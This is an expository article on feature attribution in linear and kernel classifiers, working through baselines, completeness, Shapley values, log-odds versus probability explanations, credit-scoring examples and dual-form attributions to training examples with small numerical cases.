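# Feature attribution in linear and kernel models and its relation to explanation

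## Linear classifiers, kernels and what an attribution is

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label a tumour benign or malignant, or predict whether a loan applicant will repay or default. The input is a list of numbers called features. Many classifiers compute a single real number, the score, from the features and choose the category by comparing the score with a threshold. A feature attribution divides the score among the features to show how much each one contributed to the decision. The score formulas of linear and kernel classifiers are short enough to work through on paper, so it is fairly easy to tell which parts of an attribution follow from the model and which parts someone chose.

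### Linear scores

A linear classifier has one weight per feature, collected in a vector w, and a constant b₀, the bias. Its score is

f(x) = w·x + b₀ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b₀,

and the usual rule assigns class +1 when the score is positive and class −1 otherwise. The points with score zero form a flat boundary, a hyperplane. The idea is old. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957, as Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, recount, computed a linear function of 400 pixels and sorted images by its sign.

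Logistic regression, probably the most familiar linear classifier, converts the score f(x) into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), and applies the threshold to that probability. (Some textbooks use "score" only for the probability, but here it means f(x).) A score of 2 becomes a probability of about 0.88, so a bank that requires 0.5 accepts the applicant and a bank that requires 0.9 does not, although both run the same model. An attribution of the score leaves out the threshold, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) treats as a parameter of the decision that depends on how serious false positives are relative to false negatives.

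Training chooses w and b₀ from labelled examples, usually by balancing fit against the size of the weights. Regularised logistic regression minimises the average logistic loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label) plus a penalty λ‖w‖², where a larger λ means smaller weights and a looser fit. Without the penalty, the weights grow without limit if a hyperplane can separate the training data perfectly, because scaling up a separating w and b₀ always lowers the loss.

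The support vector machine (SVM) chooses, among all hyperplanes that separate the classes, the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training point. If w and b₀ are scaled so that the nearest points have scores of +1 and −1, the margin equals 1/‖w‖, so maximising the margin keeps the weights small. Training therefore minimises ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example xᵢ with label yᵢ. A soft-margin version allows violations of this constraint but penalises them.

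Two training points are enough to check all this by hand. Let a = (2, 1) have label +1 and b = (0, 1) have label −1, and let x = (3, 2) be the input to explain. The constraints are 2w₁ + w₂ + b₀ ≥ 1 and w₂ + b₀ ≤ −1. Together they require w₁ ≥ 1, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies them is w = (1, 0), with bias b₀ = −1. So f(x) = 3 − 1 = 2, and x lies on the positive side, twice as far from the boundary as a.

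The second feature has zero weight in this fit only because the training method favors small weights. Both training points have the value 1 for that feature, so they provide no information about w₂. The weights (1, 5) with bias −6 also give a score of +1 to a and −1 to b, but they give x a score of 3 + 10 − 6 = 7.

### Kernels

Often no hyperplane separates the classes well. The standard remedy is to map each input x to a longer vector Φ(x), whose coordinates are nonlinear functions of the original features, and to train a linear classifier on those. The score becomes f(x) = w·Φ(x) + b₀. Φ(x) may be enormous, but training and prediction need only inner products between mapped inputs, and a kernel supplies these directly:

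k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′).

A similarity function k is a kernel only if, for any finite set of points, the matrix of pairwise values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is positive semidefinite. This means that the sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative, whatever weights cᵢ are given to the points.

With the linear kernel, Φ leaves the input as it is. Hardt and Recht illustrate the polynomial kernel with a single feature, where k(u, v) = (1 + uv)² is the inner product of u and v after mapping u to (1, √2·u, u²) and v likewise. For u = 2 and v = 3, the formula gives 7² = 49, and the inner product of the mapped vectors is 1 + 12 + 36 = 49. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²/2), has a feature map with infinitely many coordinates, so evaluating the kernel directly is the only practical way to use it exactly. The kernel's value is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate that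 γ sets.

| Kernel | k(x, a) | k(x, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, x·x′ | 8 | 2 |
| Polynomial, (1 + x·x′)² | 81 | 9 |
| Gaussian with γ = 1 | e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 | e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007 |

Under all three kernels, x = (3, 2) is more similar to a than to b, but how much more varies widely. These similarities matter because the score can also be written in dual form, as a weighted sum of kernel similarities to training examples, so it can be divided among examples instead of features. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes feature attribution, which concerns the input's features, from data attribution, which concerns the training data.

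Kernels can combine features in a single term, which makes attribution harder than in a linear model. With two features, the polynomial kernel (1 + x·x′)² corresponds to the coordinates 1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂² and √2x₁x₂, and the model has a weight for each. The x₁x₂ term's contribution to the score depends on both features, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

### Baselines and completeness

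Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution in a way that applies to any score. An attribution at the input x, relative to a baseline x′, is a vector (φ₁, …, φ_d) in which φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. The definition includes a baseline because people assign credit or blame to a cause by comparing what happened with a situation in which the cause is absent. A trained classifier's formula can't be computed without a value for every feature, so the baseline supplies a value to represent a feature's absence.

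For image classifiers, the usual baseline is a black image. Tabular data rarely have such a natural choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common options: the all-zeros vector, the population mean, draws from the training distribution (which make the baseline a distribution), or a neutral reference suited to the type of input. The choice changes the quantity to be explained. In the running example, the zero vector has score −1, which leaves a difference of 3 to divide among the features, while the mean of the two training points, (1, 1), has score 0, which leaves a difference of 2.

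Completeness is the property that the contributions account for exactly this difference:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′).

Completeness is also called efficiency or local accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a sanity check, and as clearly desirable when someone uses the score as a quantity, for instance to set an insurance premium. But it is a weak condition. With the mean baseline, (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−5, 7) are all complete attributions of the running example's score, although two of them are unreasonable.

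### Shapley values

The most popular way to narrow things down comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. Players form coalitions, and a value function v assigns a worth v(S) to every coalition S. How should the players share the worth of the full group N? Shapley's answer is to let them arrive one at a time in random order, to credit each player with the change in worth on arrival, and to average over all orders. For d players this gives

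φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i. The factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

In an attribution the players are features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, minus the score when none are, so v(∅) = 0. For example, if the score is just the product term from the polynomial kernel, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1) and absent features are set to 0, then each feature alone has value 0 and the pair has value 1. In either order, the feature added second contributes the full 1, so each feature gets ½ on average.

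Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for every value function:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity (or linearity): if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares.

The proof of uniqueness starts with one game for each nonempty group T of players. In that game, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T get nothing by the dummy axiom, and members of T get 1/|T| each by symmetry and efficiency. Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines the players' shares in every game. The product x₁x₂ with a zero baseline is one of these games, with T equal to both features.

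The theorem takes v as given, but a trained classifier supplies only f, so someone has to decide what score to assign when a feature is absent. For the same product and input, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the Shapley values from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1, because the second feature alone now takes the score from 0 to 1 and the first never changes it. Both sets of values satisfy the axioms, but they compare the input with different baselines.

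Absent features can be filled in with a fixed baseline, but there are other options. Marginal Shapley values fill them in from their own distribution, and conditional Shapley values use their distribution given the features that are present. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, contains a uniqueness theorem that also holds only for a given mapping from "present or absent" to actual inputs.

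Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the uniqueness result is meaningless because there are many possible value functions. That seems a little strong, since the theorem does settle how to average once v is chosen. Their more serious objection is that the axioms apply to v, while readers will naturally take them as guarantees about f. A feature that never affects the score is a dummy in f, but it can still fail to be a dummy in v. Some value functions therefore give such a feature a nonzero share without violating any axiom.

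### Three questions about a feature

The right value function depends on what the person asking wants to know. "How much does this feature matter?" can mean at least three things. It can be a question about the model (how did the feature enter the computation of this score?), about the data (how is the feature related to the label, regardless of which model is fitted?), or about causation (what would happen if somebody changed the feature in the world?).

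*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses a loan example and a cancer example to distinguish questions about a model from questions about the data. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's particular model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten features, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because conditional Shapley values also give credit to correlated features that the model may not use.

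A biologist looking for genes that influence a drug response has little interest in any one fitted model, because many others would fit about as well. Chen and colleagues took real expression measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. With a sparse linear model, ranking the genes by their conditional values put more of the 40 near the top.

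Neither experiment answers the causal question in general. In the loan experiment, the model's prediction fell, but an applicant who moves a feature to its average may be just as likely to default as before. The gene experiment was simulated so that the 40 genes drove the response. Outside a simulation, a gene may be correlated with the response without driving it.

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define a feature's causal effect as the difference between two averages, E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)], where Y is the outcome and "do" means that someone sets the feature from outside instead of observing it. They then build small causal systems in which a feature's association with the outcome, its importance in a predictor and its causal effect differ. In one, a common cause Z drives both a feature and the outcome. The feature is associated with the outcome, but it has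 little importance in a predictor that also has Z as an input, and changing it doesn't affect the outcome. In another, a feature acts on the outcome only through a second feature. The predictor can give weight to the second and little to the first, yet changing the first would have a large effect. In a third, the outcome causes the feature, so the feature predicts the outcome very well, but changing it has no effect on the outcome.

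What an attribution can describe also depends on access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method that estimates attributions from the data and predictions alone, without querying the model, and acknowledges that such a method can only aim to be true to the data.

In the running example, the second feature played no part in the score of 2 because w₂ = 0, which answers the model question. The data question has no answer for this feature because it never varies in the training set. The model depends on the first feature, which is perfectly associated with the label in the data, but we can't tell from two labelled points whether raising it from 0 to 2 would turn a negative case into a positive one.

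## Dividing a linear classifier's score among its features

A linear score is already a sum with one term per feature, so the arithmetic of dividing it is easy and most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to compare the input with. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the output to explain, normally the score f(x) = w·x + b₀.
2. Choose a baseline r, which has a value rⱼ for every feature j.
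3. Give feature j the contribution φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ).
4. Check that the contributions add up to f(x) − f(r).

The check can't fail if the arithmetic is correct, because both scores include the bias, which cancels. It is still worth doing, since a wrong sum often means the inputs are in different units from the training data.

In the running example, the weights are (1, 0), the bias is −1 and the input x = (3, 2) has a score of 2. With the zero vector as the baseline, the contributions are 1·(3 − 0) = 3 and 0·(2 − 0) = 0. They add up to 3, and adding the bias of −1 gives the score. With the mean of the two training points, (1, 1), as the baseline, the contributions are (2, 0). They add up to the score itself because the score at (1, 1) is 0.

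### The link to Shapley values

If the baseline is the mean of each feature, these contributions are exactly the marginal Shapley values. To prove it, write μⱼ for the mean of feature j. The marginal value function fills in the absent features with values from the data and averages the score, which gives, up to a constant,

v(S) = b₀ + Σ_{j in S} wⱼxⱼ + Σ_{j not in S} wⱼμⱼ.

Adding feature i to S replaces wᵢμᵢ with wᵢxᵢ, which changes v by wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) whatever else S contains. The Shapley value averages this change over all orders of adding features. Since the change is the same in every order, the Shapley value of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

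The proof uses only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so it also holds when the features are correlated. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) derives the same formula for conditional Shapley values, but only when the features are independent.

The argument also works with any single baseline in place of the mean. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that marginal Shapley values are averages of the values for individual baselines. In the running example, the baseline a = (2, 1) gives (1, 0) and the baseline b = (0, 1) gives (3, 0), which average to (2, 0) again. The spread of the data therefore has no effect on a linear model's contributions. Two populations with the same average income but very different levels of inequality would give an applicant the same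 contribution for income.

### Log-odds and probabilities

A slightly larger example helps with the remaining choices. Suppose that a bank uses logistic regression to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, with the score

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5 × income − 1 × late payments − 2 × bankruptcy.

Income is in tens of thousands of dollars a year, and bankruptcy is 1 for people who have gone bankrupt and 0 for everyone else. One applicant earns $80,000, has made two late payments and has never gone bankrupt, so the score is 0.2 + 4 − 2 = 2.2. With the mean as the baseline, the contributions are:

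| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Mean | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | +2.0 |
| Late payments | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Bankruptcy | −2 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.2 |

The baseline has a score of 1.0, and the contributions add 1.2, so the applicant's score is 2.2. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.73 for the baseline and 0.90 for the applicant.

The score of a logistic regression is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability. Contributions to the log-odds add, so their exponentials multiply the odds. The baseline's odds of repayment are about 2.7 to 1. Income multiplies them by 7.4, late payments by 0.37 and the absence of a bankruptcy by 1.22, which gives odds of about 9 to 1, or again a probability of 0.90.

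The probability itself can't be divided this way, because the logistic curve flattens out towards 0 and 1. Starting from the baseline, changing income first raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.95, a gain of 22 percentage points, while changing it last raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.90, a gain of 35 points. Shapley values average each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features can be changed, giving 29 points to income, −15 to late payments and 3 to bankruptcy. These add up to the 17-point difference, but income's share now depends on how many late payments the applicant has made.

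*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) derives Shapley values for the log-odds (or its probit equivalent), the probability and the yes-or-no decision. It covers logistic regression and probit, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, for two independent, normally distributed features. The Shapley values for the three outputs can differ on which feature matters most, and even on whether a feature counts for or against.

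In one of their cases, both features are exactly at their means and the intercept is positive. Both features then contribute zero to the linear score but a positive amount to the probability. With an intercept of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, their probit formula gives probability contributions of about 0.14 and 0.05. These are positive because the value function averages the probability over the spread of the unknown features. The probability curve is flatter above the mean than below it, so the spread lowers the average, and learning that a feature is average removes some of the spread. The calculation is correct, but few people would call the result the feature's contribution. The score is therefore usually the better quantity to explain, and using it doesn't change the decision, because a threshold on the probability is also a threshold on the log-odds. Someone who needs to forecast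 a default rate may still have reason to explain the probability.

Averaging log-odds can give a different result from averaging probabilities. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) considers log-odds that are 0 or 4 with equal chance. The average log-odds is 2, but the average probability is about 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. So the baseline's probability of 0.73 in the loan example need not equal the bank's average repayment rate.

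### The baseline and the bias

Many people multiply each weight by the feature's value without choosing a baseline. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) does this for a logistic regression and treats the sign of the product as the direction of the effect. Chen, Covert and colleagues note that this implicitly assumes zero is the right baseline. For an applicant who earns $30,000, the product is +1.5, while the contribution relative to the mean is −0.5. Both are correct, but the first is relative to an applicant with no income. The credit-risk paper also explains a tree model with SHAP values, which it measures from the average prediction, so the two sets of numbers share a baseline only if every feature has a mean of zero.

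Changing the baseline shifts a feature's contribution by the same amount for every input, so the contributions for two applicants still differ by wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves that in naive Bayes, which also adds up one log-odds term per feature, the raw terms and the Shapley values differ by a fixed shift. But such a shift can easily change which feature ranks first for a single applicant.

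An attribution with a zero baseline must also account for the bias. Credit scorecards usually list it on a separate line. The scorecard in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) starts everyone at 385 points and adds or subtracts points for each characteristic, such as −11 to +14 for an external risk estimate. Weighted by the share of people in each bracket, the points for that characteristic average about −0.1. Zero points is therefore close to average, so this scorecard's points can be read as approximate contributions relative to the mean.

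Another option is to spread the bias equally over the features. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) use this rule in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* when they illustrate their method on a linear classifier with d features, so feature j receives b₀/d + wⱼxⱼ. In the running example, the contributions are (2.5, −0.5). They sum to the score of 2, but the second feature gets −0.5 even though its weight is zero. Adding a third feature that the model also ignores would change the contributions to about (2.67, −0.33, −0.33) without changing any prediction, so listing the bias separately seems clearly better.

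A baseline on the decision boundary, where f(r) = 0, avoids the problem because the contributions then add up to the score itself. Bach and colleagues favour such baselines because, they argue, the classifier is maximally uncertain there. The mean in the running example lies on the boundary, and every other boundary point gives the same contributions, (2, 0), because only the first feature has a nonzero weight. When two or more weights are nonzero, as in the loan model, different boundary points can give different contributions.

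The natural comparison for a refused applicant may be with people the bank accepted. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses an approved case as its baseline. Regulation B, the US rule that requires lenders to give reasons for refusals, allows more than one comparison. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the rule and its official interpretations describe comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants.

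The choice of comparison group can change the main reason the applicant hears. In a simulation with a tree-based model, Sudjianto and Burakov looked at an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of their available revolving credit. Delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores when they compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit use contributed most when they chose passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27 percent of their credit on average.

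A linear model behaves the same way. Suppose an applicant in the loan example has an income of $30,000, two late payments and no bankruptcy. The score is −0.3, and the bank refuses the loan. Relative to the mean, late payments contribute −1 and income −0.5, so late payments are the main reason. Relative to a group of accepted applicants who earn $60,000 and have made 1.8 late payments on average, income contributes −1.5 and late payments only −0.2.

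### Units and coding

Converting an existing model to new units doesn't change the contributions of its features. If the bank measures income in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the applicant's distance from the mean grows from 4 to 40, and the contribution is still 2. If the bank instead trains a new model on the rescaled data, the penalty λ‖w‖² restricts income less, because a feature measured in smaller units needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. The new model may then give different scores and contributions.

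The coding of categories causes more trouble. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model that includes gender as a feature. With men coded as 0 and a zero baseline, gender contributes 0 to the prediction for a man. With men coded as 1, it contributes −10, although the two models make the same predictions. (The recoding flips the sign of the weight and adds 10 to the bias.) With a mean baseline, the contribution is the same under both codings, but the baseline person is partly male and partly female. The arithmetic still works for a linear model, but the comparison may be harder to explain.

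One-hot coding, the usual approach for a feature with more than two categories, gives each category its own 0/1 column. Regression software often drops one column and treats its category as the reference. Suppose a mortgage adds 1 point relative to renting and outright ownership adds 2. With a baseline of zero, housing contributes 2 points to an outright owner's score if renters are the reference category. If outright owners are the reference category, it contributes 0 and the bias is 2 points higher.

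With a mean baseline, a categorical variable's total contribution doesn't depend on which category is the reference, but the contributions of its individual columns do. If each category covers a third of applicants, the owner's housing total is +1 under either coding. With renters as the reference, it is the sum of −⅓ for not having a mortgage and +1⅓ for owning outright. With owners as the reference, it is the sum of +⅔ for not renting and +⅓ for not having a mortgage. It is therefore safer to report only the total, and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) likewise recommends treating the columns of one variable as a group. Adding up the columns' Shapley values is not valid for models in general, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) warns, but it gives the right answer for a linear score because no column's contribution depends on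 any other column.

### Weights, contributions and overall importance

A feature's weight is the amount the score changes when the feature increases by one unit. Its contribution is specific to one input and also depends on how far the feature's value is from the baseline. A common way to rank features across the whole population is by mean absolute contribution, which for a linear model is |wⱼ| times the feature's average distance from the baseline.

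The three can rank the same features differently. Suppose that applicants' incomes lie $15,000 from the mean on average, and their numbers of late payments 1.2 from the mean. One applicant in ten has gone bankrupt, which makes the average distance for that feature 0.18. The loan model then gives:

| Feature | Size of weight | Contribution for the first applicant | Mean absolute contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
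| Income | 0.5 | +2.0 | 0.75 |
| Late payments | 1 | −1.0 | 1.20 |
| Bankruptcy | 2 | +0.2 | 0.36 |

Bankruptcy has the largest weight, income contributed most to this applicant's score, and late payments matter most across all applicants. Ranking features by weight also depends on the units they are measured in, so the ranking means little unless the features share a scale.

A feature's weight and its contribution can also have opposite signs. A person with no late payments gets a contribution of +1 from that feature, although each late payment lowers the score. The chapter *Shapley Values* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook warns that a positive Shapley value doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction.

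Overall averages can hide features that matter a great deal for a few people. Bankruptcy has the lowest mean absolute contribution in the table, but for someone who has gone bankrupt it contributes −1.8, nearly as large in magnitude as income's contribution for the first applicant. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, faced this problem when they used mean absolute attributions to decide which features to drop from a model that predicts falls among older patients. They averaged separately over a low-risk and a high-risk group and dropped only the features that were negligible in both, which cut the number of features from 58 to 36 with no significant loss of accuracy. Their attributions came from a random survival forest, but the same problem arises with a linear model.

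### What completeness leaves open

Bach and colleagues constructed a complete but unreasonable division for a linear classifier. Their rule takes the size of each term, |wⱼxⱼ|, and divides the score in proportion:

φⱼ = f(x) · |wⱼxⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖxₖ|.

These contributions always add up to f(x), but they all have the same sign as f(x). For the first loan applicant, the terms are 4 for income, −2 for late payments and 0 for bankruptcy, so the rule gives income 1.47 and late payments 0.73 of the score of 2.2. Two late payments therefore count in favour of the loan, even though late payments have a negative weight in the model. The refused applicant also made two late payments, but in that case they count against the loan, contributing −0.17. Bach and colleagues call this shared sign unrealistic for many classification problems.

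The rule fails because it makes the contribution of late payments depend on the applicant's income. Two further requirements exclude it. Once the model and the baseline are fixed, the contribution of feature j should depend only on xⱼ, and it should be zero when xⱼ = rⱼ. If an input matches the baseline in every feature except j, all the other contributions are zero, so by completeness feature j receives the entire difference in score, wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ). Since this contribution depends only on xⱼ, it is the same for every other input with that value of xⱼ. So for a linear score, wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ) is the only formula that satisfies completeness and these two requirements.

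*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains why the first requirement matters to readers of SHAP plots. In an additive model, plotting a feature's contributions against its values shows how the prediction changes with that feature, up to a constant. In other models, changing one feature, such as a patient's age, can also change the contributions of all the others, so the plot can be misleading.

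The requirements assume the same baseline for every input. Bach and colleagues suggest using the boundary point closest to x, because their method approximates a nonlinear classifier by a linear one and the approximation is more accurate close to x. A linear classifier needs no approximation, and this baseline brings back the original problem. The closest boundary point is r = x − f(x)w/‖w‖², so the contributions become f(x)wⱼ²/‖w‖², which again all have the sign of the score. For the first loan applicant, late payments get +0.42, because the closest boundary point has 2.42 of them. The contributions also depend on the units, because distance does. If the bank measures income in thousands of dollars, income's contribution falls from 0.10 to 0.001.

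## Dividing the same score among training examples

The weights of a linear classifier come from its training data, so someone who asks why an applicant got a score of 2.2 may want to hear about past applicants instead of income and late payments. The dual form allows this because it has one term for each training example. For a linear classifier, those terms contain the same products as the feature contributions, grouped by example instead of by feature.

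### The representer theorem

Leaving out the bias for now, a kernel classifier has the score f(x) = w·Φ(x), and its norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest w that produces f. Suppose that training chooses f to minimise

L(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) + g(‖f‖),

where the loss L depends on f only through its scores on the n training examples, and g is strictly increasing. Then every minimiser has the dual form

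f(x) = β₁k(x₁, x) + … + βₙk(xₙ, x),

where the numbers βᵢ are the dual coefficients. This is the representer theorem. Kimeldorf and Wahba (1971), in *Some results on Tchebycheffian spline functions and stochastic processes*, proved it for the penalty λ‖f‖² combined with either squared error or hard constraints on the scores. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, extended it to any loss and any strictly increasing g. They allow the loss to be infinite, so the theorem also covers the support vector machine, which rules out any f that breaks a constraint yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1.

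The proof splits any w into u + v, where u is a weighted sum of the mapped training examples Φ(xᵢ) and v is perpendicular to all of them. Because v·Φ(xᵢ) = 0, the score on a training example is w·Φ(xᵢ) = u·Φ(xᵢ), so v has no effect on the loss. But v adds to the penalty, since ‖w‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖². Removing a nonzero v therefore lowers the total, so a minimiser must have w = u.

Training therefore needs to find only n numbers, even when Φ(x) has infinitely many coordinates. The theorem doesn't require a convex loss, but if the loss isn't convex, the search for those numbers may end in a local minimum. If g is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing, some minimisers may lack the dual form, but if any minimisers exist, at least one has it.

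However, the penalty must depend on the norm, and many popular penalties don't. If the only training example is (2, 1) and its score must be 1, the shortest possible weight vector is (0.4, 0.2), a multiple of the example. The ℓ1 penalty |w₁| + |w₂|, which people use to get models with few nonzero weights, selects (0.5, 0), which is not a multiple of (2, 1). In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, Tsai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) derive a substitute in which the similarity between two inputs is Σⱼ |wⱼ|xᵢⱼxⱼ, so features with zero weight drop out. For the nuclear norm, a penalty on matrices common in recommender systems, they find two decompositions of the same score, one based on users and one on items.

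The theorem does not cover some kernel methods. Cuturi's *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) gives kernel discriminant analysis as an example, and calls looking for a dual form there an arbitrary choice.

### The bias and the support vector machine

Most classifiers have a bias that the penalty doesn't include. Schölkopf and colleagues cover this case in a second theorem, which adds the bias to the dual form as a separate term. A small change to the proof also shows that the coefficients add up to zero. Let v be the part of w that is perpendicular to every difference Φ(xᵢ) − Φ(xⱼ) between training examples. Then v adds the same amount to every training score, and the bias can supply that amount without increasing the penalty, so v must again be zero. This makes w a weighted sum of differences, and each difference adds equal and opposite amounts to the coefficients of two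 examples.

In the running example, the weights (1, 5) with bias −6 separate a = (2, 1) from b = (0, 1), but the part (0, 5) only adds 5 to both training scores. Moving that 5 into the bias gives the shorter solution, w = (1, 0) with bias −1.

The usual derivation for the support vector machine gives the same constraint and a formula for the coefficients. Attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each margin constraint and form

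½‖w‖² − Σ αᵢ[yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b₀) − 1].

At the solution, the derivatives with respect to w and b₀ are both zero:

w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

The dual coefficient of example i is βᵢ = αᵢyᵢ, which has the sign of the label. The multiplier αᵢ can be positive only if the example lies exactly on the margin, where yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1. Raising the value required by the example's constraint from 1 to 1 + δ, for a small δ, raises the minimum of ½‖w‖² by about αᵢδ.

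With two training points, the second equation gives α_a = α_b. The first then gives w = α_a(a − b) = α_a(2, 0), and since w = (1, 0), both multipliers are 0.5. The input x = (3, 2) has inner products of 8 with a and 2 with b, so its score is 0.5·8 − 0.5·2 − 1 = 2, as before.

### A table of examples and features

Each inner product is itself a sum over features, so the score of a linear classifier is the bias plus a sum over all pairs of a training example and a feature. The entry for example i and feature j is

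αᵢyᵢxᵢⱼxⱼ.

Adding up column j gives xⱼ Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ = wⱼxⱼ, the contribution of feature j relative to a baseline of zero. Adding up row i gives αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x), the share of example i. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *TREX*, define an example's contribution to a prediction in this way, with a general kernel in place of the inner product. For the running example, the table is:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Example's share |
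|---|---|---|---|
| a (label +1) | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| b (label −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Feature's contribution | +3 | 0 | +3 |

Both sets of totals add up to 3, and adding the bias of −1 gives the score of 2. In the terminology of *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a is a proponent of the positive decision and b is an opponent.

The second feature contributes zero because its two entries in the table cancel. This feature accounts for 2 of the 8 points of similarity between x and a, and for all of the similarity between x and b. Because a and b have the same value for it and opposite coefficients, it raises a's share by as much as it lowers b's. So a feature that the classifier ignores can still be the only reason that a training example has a share in the score. An explanation such as "this past case counted against you because it resembles yours in feature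 2" would describe the table correctly but would be misleading about the classifier, which gives the same score whatever value feature 2 takes.

### Moving the origin

An inner product measures similarity relative to the origin, and the origin is often an accident of measurement. Suppose that we subtract (1, 1), the mean of the two training points, from every input. Then a becomes (1, 0), b becomes (−1, 0) and x becomes (2, 1). The weights are still (1, 0), the multipliers are still 0.5, and the bias changes from −1 to 0. Every input gets the same score as before, but the table changes:

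| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Example's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (label +1) | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| b (label −1) | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Feature's contribution | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Moving the origin from (0, 0) to (1, 1) switches the training example b from opposing the decision to supporting it. From (0, 0), x and b point in broadly similar directions, which counts against a positive decision because b is a negative example. They lie on opposite sides of (1, 1), which counts in favour. Both descriptions are correct, so saying that a past case "opposed" a decision means little without stating the origin.

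The new column totals are the feature contributions relative to a baseline of (1, 1), so moving the origin to a point r has the same effect on the columns as choosing r as the baseline. The rows are more sensitive than the columns in two ways.

Changing the baseline doesn't affect the difference between two applicants' feature contributions, but it can affect the difference between their example shares. With the origin at r, the shares of example i for the inputs x and x′ differ by αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ − r)·(x − x′), which depends on r. A change of origin can therefore change which of two applicants a past case helped more.

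Fixing the baseline for the features doesn't fix the example shares, either. The dual coefficients sum to zero, so we can subtract any point s from the training examples and a different point r from the input:

Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ − s)·(x − r) = w·(x − r), whatever s is.

Every column total also stays the same when s changes. With r = (1, 1), the shares are (1, 1) if s = (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5) if s = (0, 0), which makes b an opponent again. The second choice credits each example with the change in its term of the dual form when the input moves from the baseline to x, which is probably how most people would first define example shares relative to a baseline.

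The most sensible default seems to be to measure both the input and the examples from the mean of the training data, though the classifier does not require this. An example then gets a large share only if it is unusual in a way that is also relevant to the input.

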